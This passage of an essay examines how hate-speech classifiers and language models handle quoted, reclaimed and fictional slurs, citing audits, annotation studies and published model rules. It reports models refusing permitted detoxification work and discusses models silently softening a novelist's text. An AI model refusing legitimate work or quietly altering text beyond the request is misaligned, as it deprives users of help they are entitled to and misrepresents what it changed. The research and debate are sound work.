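It is also unclear how much real counterspeech gets flagged as toxic because it quotes hate. *Assessing How Hate, Counterspeech, and Toxicity Affect Hate Group Newcomers* (2024) measured the toxicity of counterspeech replies, then deleted the quoted passages, replaced common slurs with "person" and measured again. The scores hardly changed. Many of the replies were apparently rude in their own words, and few mentioned slurs. A platform that fixed every use-mention error might still remove a lot of angry counterspeech.

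Language models can make a similar mistake when they handle someone else's words. Im, Yuan and Färber (2026), in *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models*, asked nine models to rewrite hateful texts without the hate. The models often refused, even though the task was to remove the hateful content. Refusals fell substantially when the researchers translated the English text into Chinese, had the model clean it up and translated the result back. Because translation keeps most of the meaning, this drop suggests that the English wording triggered many of the refusals. Alternatively, the models' safety training may be weaker in Chinese.

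### Why the mistakes happen

Much of the problem comes from the training labels. Researchers often collect examples by searching for words that turn up in hateful posts, then ask annotators whether each text contains hateful language. An annotator who takes the question literally will say yes even if the text only quotes such language. Hartmann and colleagues found that in HateXplain, a widely used dataset, 85 per cent of sentences with neutral words for minorities were labelled "hate speech". A classifier trained on such data can score well by treating "gay" or "Muslim" as a sign of hate speech.

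Yadav and Bhardwaj found an extreme case in a public collection of 500 Hinglish comments whose compilers had replaced offensive expressions with placeholders. A rule that flagged every comment with a placeholder matched all 500 labels, so a model could get a perfect score without learning anything about misogyny.

More careful questions would produce better labels. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* asked its annotators separately whether a slur was derogatory, whom it was directed at, and whether the author was quoting, recalling or discussing it. It also told them that "derogatory" doesn't mean the same as "offensive".

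AI systems can also mistake a mention for a use because they lack the surrounding conversation. HateCheck presents every text on its own, and a moderation service often receives only the comment a website sends it. Suppose Hermione writes that a stranger shouted at her, a friend asks what he said, and she answers "mudblood". Nothing in her one-word answer shows that she is quoting, so even a perfect reader would need the rest of the thread to tell.

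People also leave out quotation marks, particularly online, but adding them may not help. Among replies to hate speech, GPT-4 wrongly flagged 29 per cent of those with quotation marks and 7 per cent of those without. This is weak evidence because the percentages imply that only seven replies had quotation marks, although replies to misinformation showed the same pattern. Gligorić and colleagues suggest that people who quote word for word repeat harsher language. If so, the most accurate reports of abuse are the most likely to be removed.

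### A victim's post

Imagine that Hermione posts this to a neighbourhood group:

> Walking home tonight and a man followed me to my door yelling mudblood, go back where you came from, your kind don't belong here. I was born here. Did anyone on Mill Lane see him?

She uses no quotation marks, but no human reader would think that she is abusing her neighbours. The post gives several cues:

- "A man … yelling" tells the reader whose words come next.
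- "Me" and "my door" show that she was the target.
- "Your kind" makes sense only as something the man said to her. If the words were her own, she would be addressing the group.
- "I was born here" answers him.
- The last sentence explains why she is posting: she wants witnesses.

Suppose a crude classifier adds up points for suspicious phrases, with 0.6 for "mudblood", 0.2 for "go back where you came from", 0.1 for "don't belong here" and nothing for anything else. The man's shout scores 0.9, and so does Hermione's post, because it contains everything he said. With a threshold of 0.7, the site hides both. The cues "yelling" and "see him" are worth nothing, so they can't lower her score. If she had written "the M-word" instead of "mudblood", her post would have scored 0.3 and stayed up.

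Real classifiers take account of word order and surrounding words, and a current language model would very likely understand the post. But the post is harder than the standard tests in one respect, because Hermione only reports what happened and never says that the man was wrong to call her that. HateCheck has no category for such reports. In its counterspeech examples, the speaker nearly always says that the abuse was wrong or tells somebody to stop. In the misinformation experiment, models made fewer mistakes when a reply bluntly called something fake or misleading.

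### The rule a system follows in practice

Perspective's "identity attack" score is meant to find "negative or hateful comments targeting someone because of their identity". That description concerns a comment's attitude and target, so it should exclude a sentence that quotes an attack to condemn it. In 2020 Perspective still flagged most such counterspeech, behaving more like a ban on certain phrases than a test of attitude and target.

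A developer can check for this with four sentences:

| Sentence | Ban on the word | Policy on meaning or attitude |
|---|---|---|
| Mudbloods don't belong here. | Flag | Flag |
| He told me mudbloods don't belong here. | Flag | Allow |
| People with parents like yours don't belong here. | Allow | Flag |
| He told me people with parents like mine don't belong here. | Allow | Allow |

Only the middle two sentences distinguish between the rules, and systems have failed on both kinds. In an example from *Safety-Flag*, the small model OLMo-2-7B allowed a statement that contained no slur but said disabled children should be barred from public schools. *Beyond Keywords* (2025) found that language models marked "autie" and "aspie" as ableist even when autistic people used the words for themselves. They also accepted descriptions of autism as a "deficit" or an "illness", despite 58 examples showing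 that people had judged such language anti-autistic.

The ban that Anderson and Lepore describe doesn't cover neutral words, but the services that Hartmann and colleagues tested often gave harmless sentences higher scores for containing words like "gay" and "Muslim". A classifier trained on similar data about wizards could penalise even "muggle-born".

MiniMax comes closer to real prohibitionism, since it flagged the words even when it identified them as quotations. Whether that is a mistake depends on the theory. HateCheck defines hate speech as abuse aimed at a protected group or its members, so its labels rest on the assumption that quoting abuse to condemn it is harmless. A silentist could say that MiniMax was right about any quoted slur, though most of HateCheck's quotations contain ordinary insults like "scum". Wang and Song asked the models to label hate speech without defining it,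 so MiniMax applied its own standard.

A developer who wants a model like MiniMax to allow quotations should therefore say so in the policy, because better reading wouldn't fix the problem. But an explicit exception can have side effects. When Melis and colleagues told the small model Mistral that attacks on someone's personality or opinions don't count as hate speech, its error rate on misleading but harmless texts fell from 34.8 to 23.3 per cent. Its error rate on hateful texts with disguised spellings rose from 20.8 to 29.2 per cent, although the exception didn't mention spelling.

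## Can AI systems recognise reclaimed slurs?

A quoted slur usually comes with some clue that the words are somebody else's, but a reclaimed slur can have the same wording as an insult. "All right, mudblood?" is friendly from a muggle-born and insulting from Draco. Early classifiers handled such language badly. One trained for *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) flagged 46.3 per cent of the African American English tweets that annotators had found inoffensive, compared with 9 per cent of those in English typical of white users. *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias* (Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues, 2024) tested five models on LGBT slurs in posts adapted from tweets by non-binary people. The models did worst when the wording showed that the writer belonged to the group the slur targets. On those posts,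 about 95 per cent of GPT-3.5's flags were false alarms.

### What community members made of 300 posts

*IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, published in April 2026, put the question to people from communities that have reclaimed the words. It used 100 posts containing the n-word, 100 containing the f-word and 100 containing the b-word. Six people annotated each of the first two sets and nine annotated the third. They saw only the text, and answered several questions about each post:

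- Supposing that the author is in-group, is this pride reclamation, insular reclamation or neither?
- Supposing nothing about the author, is the use derogatory?
- Should a moderation model report the post as hate speech if the author is in-group? What if the author is out-group?

The study measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

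Perfect agreement gives 1, and answers unrelated to the posts give about 0. Researchers consider 0.80 high. The percentages below come from the study's counts of individual answers.

| | N-word | F-word | B-word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement on type of reclamation | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| Agreement on whether the use is derogatory | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| Answers that called the use reclaimed | 73% | 49% | 36% |
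| Answers in favour of reporting an in-group author | 24% | 29% | 41% |
| Answers in favour of reporting an out-group author | 54% | 56% | 56% |
| Perspective's average gap, in-group author | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Perspective's average gap, out-group author | 0.14 | 0.30 | 0.22 |

Annotators' difficulty telling pride and insular reclamation apart explains little of their disagreement. Merging the two categories raised agreement only to 0.10 for the f-word and 0.21 for the b-word, and lowered it to −0.03 for the n-word.

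The last two rows compare Perspective's "identity attack" score with the share of annotators who would report the post. If half of them would report a post that Perspective scores at 0.9, the gap is 0.4. Perspective gave every post containing the n-word a score of at least 0.40, including one that only expressed amazement that somebody had "doubled down". Its scores for posts by Black authors were therefore much higher than the share of annotators who would report them.

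The small gap of 0.14 for out-group authors isn't much of a success, because Perspective could have come about that close without telling one post from another. Annotators agreed no better than chance about which of those posts to report (an alpha of −0.06), and 54 per cent of their answers favoured reporting. If six people answered at random at that rate, a tool that gave every post a score of 0.54 would have an average gap of about 0.17.

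### Eight systems against a constant answer

Chance and Chang used the same 300 posts for their audit. They tested the four moderation systems from the earlier policy comparison and four general-purpose models: GPT-4o, small versions of Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2, and WildLlama, a model trained on chatbot conversations. They merged the two kinds of reclamation, counted "neither" as derogatory, and treated the annotators' majority answer as correct.

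Their main measure is Cohen's kappa, which corrects the agreement between two sets of labels for chance:

κ = (p₀ − pₑ) ÷ (1 − pₑ)

Here p₀ is the share of posts on which the system and the majority agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. For the three slurs combined, the systems scored between −0.10 and 0.30. For the n-word, almost every score was negative, and the highest was 0.04.

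Accuracy can make such results look better than they are. The majority called about 59 per cent of the posts reclaimed, so a program that labels every post "reclaimed" is right 59 per cent of the time. Its p₀ is 0.59, and its pₑ is also 0.59, because it always gives that label and the majority gives it 59 per cent of the time. Its kappa is 0 ÷ 0.41, or zero. Only two systems, GPT-4o and OpenAI's Omni-Moderation, beat 59 per cent accuracy, and they did so only with a prompt that explained reclamation.

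A program that always answers "reclaimed" also does well on F1, scoring about 0.74. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of reclaimed posts a system finds with how often it is right when it calls a post reclaimed. ShieldGemma, the best of the moderation systems by this measure, scored 0.64 after Chance and Chang amended its policy. On these posts, a system can therefore get a high F1 by being lenient, whether or not it can recognise reclamation.

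WildGuard made the opposite error and flagged nearly everything, which gave it an F1 of zero and an accuracy of 37 per cent, though these posts were also outside its main purpose. Llama Guard 3 flagged reclaimed uses of the n-word and f-word at high rates, almost always as hate, although its written policy covers only content that demeans or dehumanises people.

### How good are the labels?

Kappas this low could mean that the systems interpret slurs poorly or that the majority labels are a poor standard of comparison. The audit gives reasons to suspect both.

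Suppose someone posts "Mudbloods never answer their owls". This is a fond complaint from a muggle-born but an insult from Draco. The annotators had to assume an in-group author when they decided whether a slur was reclaimed, but Chance and Chang's basic prompt doesn't specify the author. A model's answer of "derogatory" may therefore result from assuming an out-group author like Draco, rather than from misunderstanding the post.

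The n-word answers show how much this supposition can matter. Annotators chose "neither" in 161 of 600 answers when they supposed an in-group author, but called the use derogatory in 276 without that supposition. So in at least 115 cases, the same annotator accepted a use as reclaimed and also called it derogatory. In some of these cases, the annotator may have doubted that the author was Black. In others, the author may have used a reclaimed word to put somebody down, which annotators couldn't record when they had to choose between "reclaimed" and "derogatory".

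Sap and colleagues had already shown that information about a tweet's author changes how annotators label it. They told some annotators that a tweet was in African American English and asked them to treat the dialect as a sign of the author's race. The share of answers calling such tweets offensive to somebody fell from 42.5 to 33.1 per cent.

Counting "neither" as derogatory causes a different problem, because some uses are not reclaimed but don't insult anyone. Several posts used the f-word in its British sense of a cigarette, and the b-word sometimes referred to an actual dog. A quoted slur may not be reclaimed either. If most annotators answered "neither" for such a post, the audit would penalise a system for rightly leaving it alone.

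The n-word labels are the least reliable. If annotators' answers don't depend on which post they are reading, luck decides which posts get a derogatory majority, and even an excellent reader couldn't predict the labels. An alpha of −0.03 suggests that the n-word labels are close to this. Chance and Chang conclude that the systems fail most on language reclaimed within Black communities. That may be true, but the kappas can't establish it, because they measure agreement with labels that are also least reliable there. The flagging rates are better evidence. Annotators accepted the n-word as reclaimed from an in-group author in nearly three-quarters of their answers, so a tool that flags almost every such post disagrees with them however their answers are turned into labels.

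Omni-Moderation's results are also hard to interpret. Chance and Chang describe it as a service that returns numerical scores, but they also analyse written explanations from it. They attribute these explanations to an "integrated configuration", which they don't describe, and say elsewhere that Omni-Moderation shares a base model with GPT-4o. A general-purpose model may have written the explanations. If so, Omni-Moderation's place among the two best systems is weak evidence about the scores a website would receive from the service.

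All the systems are also fairly old. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and the other general-purpose models are small. Current models handle quoted slurs much better than their predecessors, and they may well handle reclaimed ones better too. They would still have trouble matching labels that the annotators disagreed on.

### Explaining reclamation to a model

Chance and Chang also tried steering, which means changing a model's judgement by adding definitions or instructions to its prompt. The longer prompt defined a reclaimed use as an expression of pride, camaraderie or in-group identity. It added that group members can say derogatory things to one another, and instructed the model to assume the author was in-group.

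F1 rose by 0.11 to 0.27 for GPT-4o, Gemma 2, Omni-Moderation and ShieldGemma, but fell for Llama 3.1 and WildLlama. Gemma 2 improved most clearly because, for all three slurs, most of the answers it changed became correct. When Llama 3.1 and WildLlama changed an answer, they were more often wrong than right.

The longer prompt added the definitions and the in-group author together, so the effect of each is unknown. Dorn and colleagues had tested such changes separately. When they told the older model LLaMA 2 that an in-group member had written a post, the share of its flags that were correct barely changed, from 19 to 18 per cent. Adding four worked examples with explanations raised it to 40 per cent. This result comes from one weak model, but it suggests that examples from the community might help more than definitions, and Chance and Chang didn't test any examples.

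Steering also changed the models' explanations. Without definitions, they tended to describe reclaimed uses of the b-word as affectionate or playful, and reclaimed uses of the f-word in terms of LGBT identity and relationships. With definitions, they wrote about identity, camaraderie and pride regardless of the slur. The word "reclamatory", which appeared only in the longer prompt, became the most characteristic term in explanations of why an n-word post was derogatory.

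Chance and Chang conclude that definitions change how models justify a decision more than how they make it. The models' use of a definition's terms can't prove this alone, as Chance and Chang partly acknowledge. A conscientious human moderator would also repeat those terms when explaining how the definition applied to a post. Stronger evidence comes from a harder task, in which the models had to choose among eight contexts, such as quotation, sarcasm and discussion of the slur. Definitions raised Gemma 2's accuracy from 25 to 41 per cent and GPT-4o's from 35 to 40 per cent, but WildLlama's fell from 28 to 5 per cent because it started using only three of the eight categories.

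For ShieldGemma, the researchers added a sentence to its hate speech policy stating that reclaimed language is not a violation. Its average violation score fell by 0.13 for reclaimed posts and 0.06 for derogatory ones. Chance and Chang call this a uniform shift that didn't help the model distinguish the two, but a fall twice as large for reclaimed posts isn't uniform. The figures for each slur make the picture more complicated:

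- For the n-word, scores fell by 0.15 for reclaimed posts and 0.13 for derogatory ones, which is almost no difference.
- For the b-word, they fell by 0.02 and 0.05, so the derogatory posts benefited more.

By elimination, the new sentence must have separated reclaimed from derogatory posts best for the f-word. Part of the overall difference comes from the mix of posts, because the n-word set had the most reclaimed uses and some of the largest falls in score. The new sentence therefore seems to have helped ShieldGemma recognise reclaimed uses of one of the three slurs. It also made the model more likely to miss real abuse, since some derogatory posts that had scored just above the 0.5 cut-off would now fall below it.

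### A competition in three languages

Other researchers have studied reclaimed slurs outside English. *MultiPRIDE at EVALITA 2026* (Ferrando, Draetta and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition in which 19 teams tried to detect reclaimed LGBT terms in 4,983 posts from Twitter and Reddit. Five native speakers, some LGBT and some not, labelled each post, so the labels don't reflect only the LGBT community's judgments.

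The competition ranked systems by macro F1, which is the average of the F1 for reclaimed posts and the F1 for all other posts. The third column of figures shows the approximate score of a program that always answers "not reclaimed".

| Language | Reclaimed posts | Agreement (alpha) | Always "not reclaimed" | Best system, text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 19% | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| Spanish | 15% | 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.78 |
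| English | 9% | 0.16 | 0.48 | 0.64 |

The systems did best in Italian, where people agreed most. Three languages are too few to prove a connection, and Italian also had the most reclaimed examples to learn from. But the Italian result shows that software can match human labels closely when the labels are reasonably consistent.

A system could do well on much of the Italian test in MultiPRIDE by memorising spellings, so a high score doesn't show that it understood reclamation. Of the test posts containing the ordinary word "trans", 5 were reclaimed uses and 451 were not. Three forms of an Italian equivalent of the f-slur, spelled with two letters swapped, appeared 61 times and were always reclaimed. The masculine form with its usual spelling was reclaimed 43 times and not reclaimed 105 times. *MilaNLP at MultiPRIDE* (Crescenzi, Muti and Nozza, 2026) reports strong results from a system based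 on the frequencies of words and letter sequences.

On the articulation account, a playful respelling, such as one with swapped letters, could acquire friendlier associations than the standard spelling. The Italian posts fit that prediction, but people who already mean the word kindly may be more likely to choose the respelling.

The winning English entry used Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small model from 2025, and told it which terms people have reclaimed. It scored only 0.64, but some of the English labels are doubtful. In one post labelled as reclaimed, the writer claims to use a slur for trans people only when working on cars, and calls trans people too fabulous to abbreviate. The joke is friendly, but nothing in it suggests that a trans person is reclaiming the word.

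Teams working on Italian and Spanish could also use authors' profile biographies, but more than half of the entries that tried the task both with and without biographies did worse with them, and none gained much more than 0.03. Knowing more about the author should help, since reclamation depends so much on who is speaking, but many biographies contained only phrases like "Music lover" or "Madrid".

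Tedeschini and Fasulo (2026), in *AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE*, used a language model to predict from each author's post and biography whether the author was LGBT or an ally, then trained part of their classifier on those predictions. In development tests it scored 0.88 for Italian and 0.64 for Spanish, compared with 0.90 and 0.67 for a plain classifier. The differences were small enough to be chance, so there is so far no gain in accuracy to weigh against the risks of such profiling. Tedeschini and Fasulo acknowledge that it threatens people's privacy and may stereotype them. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* opposes predicting authors' identities at all, on the grounds that it supports surveillance.

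### Does a reclaimed word have one settled meaning?

Jeshion holds that reclamation ends when new conventions take hold, and Ritchie gives the reclaimed word a definite second meaning. If muggle-borns shared such a convention for "mudblood", we might expect them to agree about which posts follow it. The annotators mostly didn't agree, which seems to count against both accounts.

People can share a convention and still disagree about a particular sentence, so the annotators' disagreement is weaker evidence against a shared convention than it may seem. Everyone knows that "bank" has two meanings, but two readers could still take "Meet me at the bank" to mean different places. One of the b-word posts said that certain women wanted "a lemonade moment". One annotator took this as a reference to Beyoncé and another thought it was nonsense, so they gave opposite labels without disagreeing about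 what the b-word can mean.

Dorn and colleagues found much more agreement among their six gender-queer annotators, with a kappa of 0.80 when the annotators assumed the author was in-group. But most of the conditions in the study's definition of a harmful post applied only to out-group authors, so annotators who followed it would usually have called an in-group post harmless, whatever they thought the slur meant. The researchers also removed 88 cases in which one annotator saw harm and another saw none. Their result therefore doesn't show that the community has a settled convention either.

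The interviews in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* count more strongly against the idea that a slur has one settled meaning. A trans interviewee doesn't reclaim the f-word and regards it as out-group language, because gay men who aren't trans have done more to reclaim it. Other interviewees said that younger people are more likely than older people to use the b-word in a reclaimed way, and that its use is more plainly misogynistic in some countries outside the United States. Context within a post would not settle these differences, because they concern who has reclaimed the word and for whom.

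Ritchie could reply that the hidden "we" in a reclaimed slur refers to different groups in different circles. For some speakers the f-word's "we" means gay men, and for others it means all LGBT people. That reply is reasonable, but accepting it means giving up the idea that a word is either reclaimed or not. Jeshion could say that some speakers have adopted new conventions and others haven't. A model could then learn that a particular circle of friends has reclaimed the f-word, but it couldn't infer from this how a trans stranger would want to be addressed.

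Anderson and Lepore face the same difficulty with their exemption for in-group speakers, since members of a group may disagree about whom the ban exempts. But one result from the study fits their view rather well. Annotators' wish to report a post was 56 percentage points more likely to depend on the author's group when the n-word appeared in a quotation than when the post discussed identity. We would expect the author's group to matter for quotations if the word is under a ban that exempts Black speakers, but not if quoting a slur is harmless in itself. The sample is small, so this is only suggestive.

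Bianchi's account best explains the disagreement, because annotators who see one line from a stranger often can't tell whether it is ironic. Her account predicts that they would agree more if they knew who was speaking and to whom. In MultiPRIDE, agreement was lowest in English, the only language without author biographies. This is weak evidence for the prediction, because the languages differ in many other ways. A proper test would show people the same posts with and without the surrounding conversation.

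The editor in case E has an easier task than these annotators because it has the user's whole story and doesn't have to decide what the f-word means to gay men in general. A guard model that receives only one sentence of the story has much less context.

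## What should an AI do when a story calls for a slur?

The novelist in case D is asking the AI to invent dialogue for a bigot, not to quote anybody. A reporter covering Draco's insult can only repeat or hide the word Draco chose, but a novelist who invents the character could give him a different line.

Writers of fiction have their own excuse, which is that they are only pretending. The philosopher John Searle argued in 1975 that novelists pretend to make assertions, without meaning to deceive anyone. In a third-person story, the novelist pretends to report events, and in a first-person story, the novelist pretends to be somebody else reporting them. OpenAI takes a similar view when it tells its models that they may say untrue things in creative writing, where a reasonable user doesn't expect the truth. Pretence excuses false claims, but whether it also excuses slurs depends on what makes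 a slur wrong.

### Character and narrator

A slur can enter a story in at least three ways:

- A character says it: "Out of my way, mudblood," said Draco.
- A narrator who shares the prejudice uses it. Draco tells the story and writes, "I had nearly reached the door when the mudblood spoke to me."
- A narrator who doesn't share it uses it anyway: "The mudblood opened her book and began to read."

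| Account | Draco speaks | Draco narrates | A fair-minded narrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic | Draco makes the claim; the author only pretends to. | The same. | The narrator insults Hermione without believing the insult. |
| Expressivist | The contempt is Draco's. | The contempt is Draco's, for the whole book. | Nobody in the story has the contempt, so readers suspect the author. |
| Prohibitionist | The banned word is on the page. | The same, probably more often. | The same. |
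| Articulation | The reader still feels the sting. | The same. | The same. |

The third sentence is bad writing as well as offensive, unless the author wants readers to doubt the narrator. But a slur outside quotation marks isn't always the narrator's. In "Draco looked up. The mudblood was early again", most readers will take the second sentence as Draco's thought. An AI that writes in this style has to make it clear whose thoughts the reader is following, and an AI that screens the story has to notice when a slur is part of a character's thoughts.

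Pretence also doesn't cover slurs used to describe a story from the outside. Hom and May compare slurs with fictional terms because, on their theory, there are no mudbloods, just as there are no unicorns. *Pejorative Discourse is not Fictional* replies that people can use fictional terms to describe a story without committing themselves to the fiction. A critic can write that Harry meets a unicorn without sounding as if she believes in unicorns, but if she writes that Harry befriends a mudblood, she sounds as if she shares Draco's contempt for muggle-borns. So an AI that summarises a novel should write "muggle-born", even if the novel uses the slur often.

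### Who answers for the word?

People blame authors for what bigots say in their books, so pretence cannot fully explain how slurs work in fiction. Bolinger notes that viewers who found the n-word excessive in Quentin Tarantino's *Pulp Fiction* and *Jackie Brown* blamed Tarantino, not the characters or actors. She also denies that artists merely mention slurs, because a slur on stage keeps its emotional force, which is often why the artist wanted it. On her account, the blame goes to whoever decided to put the word in the work.

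She treats a successful artistic use as a kind of forced choice, and predicts that audiences will accept it if the work needs the slur and has a good enough purpose to justify it. Two films illustrate the prediction. *42*, about the baseball player Jackie Robinson, contains the n-word 46 times, 30 of them in a scene that re-enacts an opposing manager's heckling, and caused little argument. *Django Unchained*, a violent and often comic western about slavery, contains it 110 times, and many viewers found the number of uses and the joking tone flippant. The films differ in so many other ways that comparing them is only a weak test of the prediction.

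"Forced" is also too strong, since a novelist can always rewrite the scene. Falbo argues in *Slurs, Neutral Counterparts, and What You Could Have Said* that accounts like Bolinger's overstate the role of the neutral word a speaker could have chosen. That seems right, at least for fiction. The realistic alternative to Draco's "mudblood" is almost always another insult, or a sentence reporting that he said something vile, because "muggle-born" would make him polite.

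Stojnić and Lepore reach a similar practical view from a very different theory. They think that the associations attached to a slur's spelling and sound can serve an artistic purpose, but that using them remains "inherently risky" whatever the artist intends. Neither theory supports a blanket ban on slurs in fiction, but under both, the fact that a character is speaking is not enough to excuse the author.

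### *Huckleberry Finn* without the n-word

Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn* contains the n-word 219 times. In 2011 NewSouth Books published an edition in which the Twain scholar Alan Gribben replaced it with "slave". Gribben said teachers had told him they wanted to teach the novel but felt they no longer could.

That is a serious argument. A Black student whose class reads the book aloud may hear the word dozens of times, and she learns nothing from the later repetitions that she didn't learn from the first few. Gribben also didn't take Twain's text away from anyone, since other publishers kept it in print.

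The case against the edition starts with the narrator, Huck, a boy who has absorbed the prejudices of a slaveholding town and uses its vocabulary even while he helps Jim escape. He believes that helping Jim is wicked and decides to do it anyway. Readers are supposed to see that his conscience is mistaken, and they see it less clearly if he talks as though he already doubts those prejudices. Bolinger notes that when a child in a story uses a slur, like Scout in *To Kill a Mockingbird*, readers tend to be angry with the society around the child, and Huck is a good example of this.

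"Slave" also differs in meaning from the slur. Huck's father rages that a Black professor from Ohio is free and allowed to vote at home, so calling the man a slave would contradict the complaint. In another scene, Huck invents a steamboat accident. When a woman asks whether anybody was hurt, he says no, but that it killed a Black man, whom he refers to with the n-word. She is relieved and says that sometimes people do get hurt. With "slave," the exchange is still horrifying, but it seems to be about the victim's legal status rather than his race.

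A masked edition would have been better. "N\*\*\*\*\*" shows readers which word Huck used, preserves his prejudice and can also refer to the free professor. On the articulation account, it should also hurt readers less, though a teacher reading aloud would still have to decide what to say. An AI asked to prepare a classroom text could offer this version and say what it had changed. If someone asks for Twain's words, the AI should give them, because a silent substitution would be a misquotation.

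### The novelist's bigot

Gribben was altering a book whose author was dead, whereas the novelist in case D can tell the AI what she wants and reject what she doesn't like. Suppose she is writing a dinner scene in which an elderly wizard meets his granddaughter's muggle-born fiancé. In one version the old man says, "In my day we wouldn't have had your sort at the table." His contempt is unmistakable, and a slur would add little.

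In another version, the old man is charming all evening, then turns to the cook and asks whether the mudblood would like more soup. The fiancé puts down his spoon and leaves. If the old man had said "muggle-born", the fiancé would have no apparent reason to leave. The scene depends on the slur, so the AI should write it. Some writers would prefer to have the narrator say that the old man "used the word" and let readers supply it, but that is the novelist's decision.

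It also matters who chooses the slur. If it is in her draft or she asks for it by name, she has made the choice that Bolinger thinks speakers are to blame for, and the AI is closer to an actor with a script. If she asks only for "something a bigot would say", the AI is making the choice. It should then try the line without a slur and mention that she can have a harsher version, unless the scene is like the one with the soup.

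Some users ask for a story as a pretext for abuse. The user in case A, who wanted a taunt for a classmate, could ask instead for a "short story" in which Draco calls her a mudblood outside the gates of her real school. Signs of bad faith include a target who is a private individual, details that only her acquaintances would recognise, no plot apart from the insults, and a plan to send her the result. The presence of a real person isn't enough, since *42* has an actor shout slurs at a character based on a real man. The AI can offer to change the name and the setting, which would defeat a bully's purpose without harming most novelists' work. A memoirist might object to the changes, but he is reporting what somebody really said, so his request is more like quotation.

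### What the published rules imply for fiction

The October 2025 Model Spec makes an exception for critical, analytical or educational contexts but doesn't specify whether a novel counts. There is a case for excluding novels. OpenAI names artistic contexts in its exception for erotica and gore, but not here. It also asks for depictions "from an objective point of view", a standard that doesn't suit a villain's dialogue. And it wants models to decline a request for racist jokes, so a playful or fictional frame is clearly not enough.

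The lenient reading is at least as good. "Depictions" is a natural word for what novels contain, and a novel that exposes bigotry is critical of it. OpenAI's ban on sexual content involving minors applies to material "whether fictional or real", but its rule on hateful content has no such phrase. The document also instructs models to help with role-play and creative work without imposing an objective point of view, but that instruction ranks below the rule on hateful content, so it can't settle the matter by itself.

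On either reading, a novelist whose book plainly condemns the old wizard is safer than one who leaves the judgement to her readers. This gives novelists a bad incentive to be preachy. Adding "artistic" to the list of exceptions would remove that incentive, and the ban on endorsing hatred would still exclude propaganda written as a story.

OpenAI can be relaxed about swearing in creative work. One example in its 2025 Model Spec approves rap lyrics about cats with a swear word in every line. That example was among the style rules, and *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI has since dropped most of them. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents the new version, dated 29 October 2026, as a way to help models use good judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation. *OpenAI Updates Its Model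 Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares the old and new texts and finds them similar in philosophy and in practice. A complete reversal on slurs in fiction therefore seems unlikely, though even a small change of wording could matter a good deal.

Because Anthropic relies on judgement, a novelist who wants a slur in a story has a better argument for including it but less certainty that the AI will write it. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) says that unhelpfulness is never "trivially 'safe'". Askell and colleagues also worry that training a model on a narrow rule can teach it to see itself as caring more about covering itself than about the person it is helping. A rule against ever writing a slur in fiction could plausibly have that effect.

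A model may soften the line instead of refusing. OpenAI says that its models since GPT-5 tend to explain briefly what they can't provide and then help with the rest. For the dinner scene, that might mean a complete draft with a milder word and a note. This is tolerable, because the novelist can put the slur back herself. Softening the line without a note is worse than refusing, since she may not notice that the fiancé no longer has a reason to leave. It also conflicts with OpenAI's instruction not to change parts of a text that the user didn't ask to change. Askell and colleagues similarly say that someone who wants an essay to flow better probably doesn't want its content changed.

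The refusal experiment by Im, Yuan and Färber is little help in judging how often novelists meet either problem, because its models were removing hate, not writing a bigot's dialogue. A more useful test would give models three versions of the dinner scene: one with the slur already in the draft, one with a request for the slur by name, and one with a request only for a bigot. It should count refusals, announced changes and silent changes separately, because a model that never refuses could still ruin the scene by changing it.

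### Role-play

The reader of a novel overhears Draco insulting Hermione. In role-play, the AI speaks as Draco and may be addressing the user. If she belongs to the group the slur targets, "you" refers to a real member of that group. The AI is still pretending, so nobody has asserted anything about her. But the contempt is only Draco's as long as she experiences him as a character, and after three hours of conversation with a companion app, she may no longer clearly do so.

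Under OpenAI's ranking of its rules, an AI playing Draco Malfoy may call a user an insufferable know-it-all if she asks for it, but probably may not call her a real slur for her own group. This is a sensible default. An AI should never be the first to aim a slur at the user, even when a developer has written its persona, because the user didn't choose the word.

Rehearsal is the hard case. Suppose a muggle-born teacher expects abuse from a pupil's father and wants to practise staying calm, so she asks the AI to play him and use a slur she names. A milder insult may be enough for the first attempt, but if she is afraid of freezing at that particular word, a paraphrase won't prepare her for it. The AI should use the slur, and stop playing the father as soon as she steps out of the role-play. OpenAI's exception for educational contexts might cover this, though a cautious model could easily treat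 the request as falling outside it.

The AI has an easier job when the user plays the bigot. If the AI is playing Hermione, for example, she can be hurt, furious or bored by the insult without repeating the word.

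## Can one theory guide every decision about slurs?

The table gives what each of the three main families of theory implies for the slur, or apparent slur, in the six test cases.

| Case | Semantic | Expressivist | Prohibitionist |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: taunt | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| B: old letter | Write | Write | Describe |
| C: complaint | Write | Write | Describe |
| D: bigot's dialogue | Write | Write | Avoid |
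| E: reclaimed word | Keep | Keep | Unclear |
| F: Mandarin filler | Keep | Keep | Keep |

The semantic and expressivist columns are identical, so the practical disagreement in these six cases is between prohibitionism and the other two theories. Those two columns would differ for a post like "Hermione is not a mudblood", which Hom and May would count as harmless and an expressivist probably wouldn't.

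### The taunt

Under all three families, the AI should not write a slur for the user in case A, who wants to taunt a classmate. If he then asks for a taunt without a slur, prohibitionism gives no reason to refuse. The other two families give a reason if the taunt demeans muggle-borns, but not if it mocks Hermione's teeth, because that taunt doesn't target a group. The AI should refuse to mock her teeth as well, since the purpose is to hurt her. A rule against helping bullies therefore settles case A, and a theory of slurs adds only that some taunts are worse than others.

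The agreement also depends on the user being hostile. Suppose he says that he and the classmate are both muggle-born, are best friends, and always talk like this. If so, the ban may exempt him, and the word may be a greeting. But his claim could be false, and the classmate, who would suffer for it, isn't in the conversation to correct him. The AI could offer teasing that would be harmless either way.

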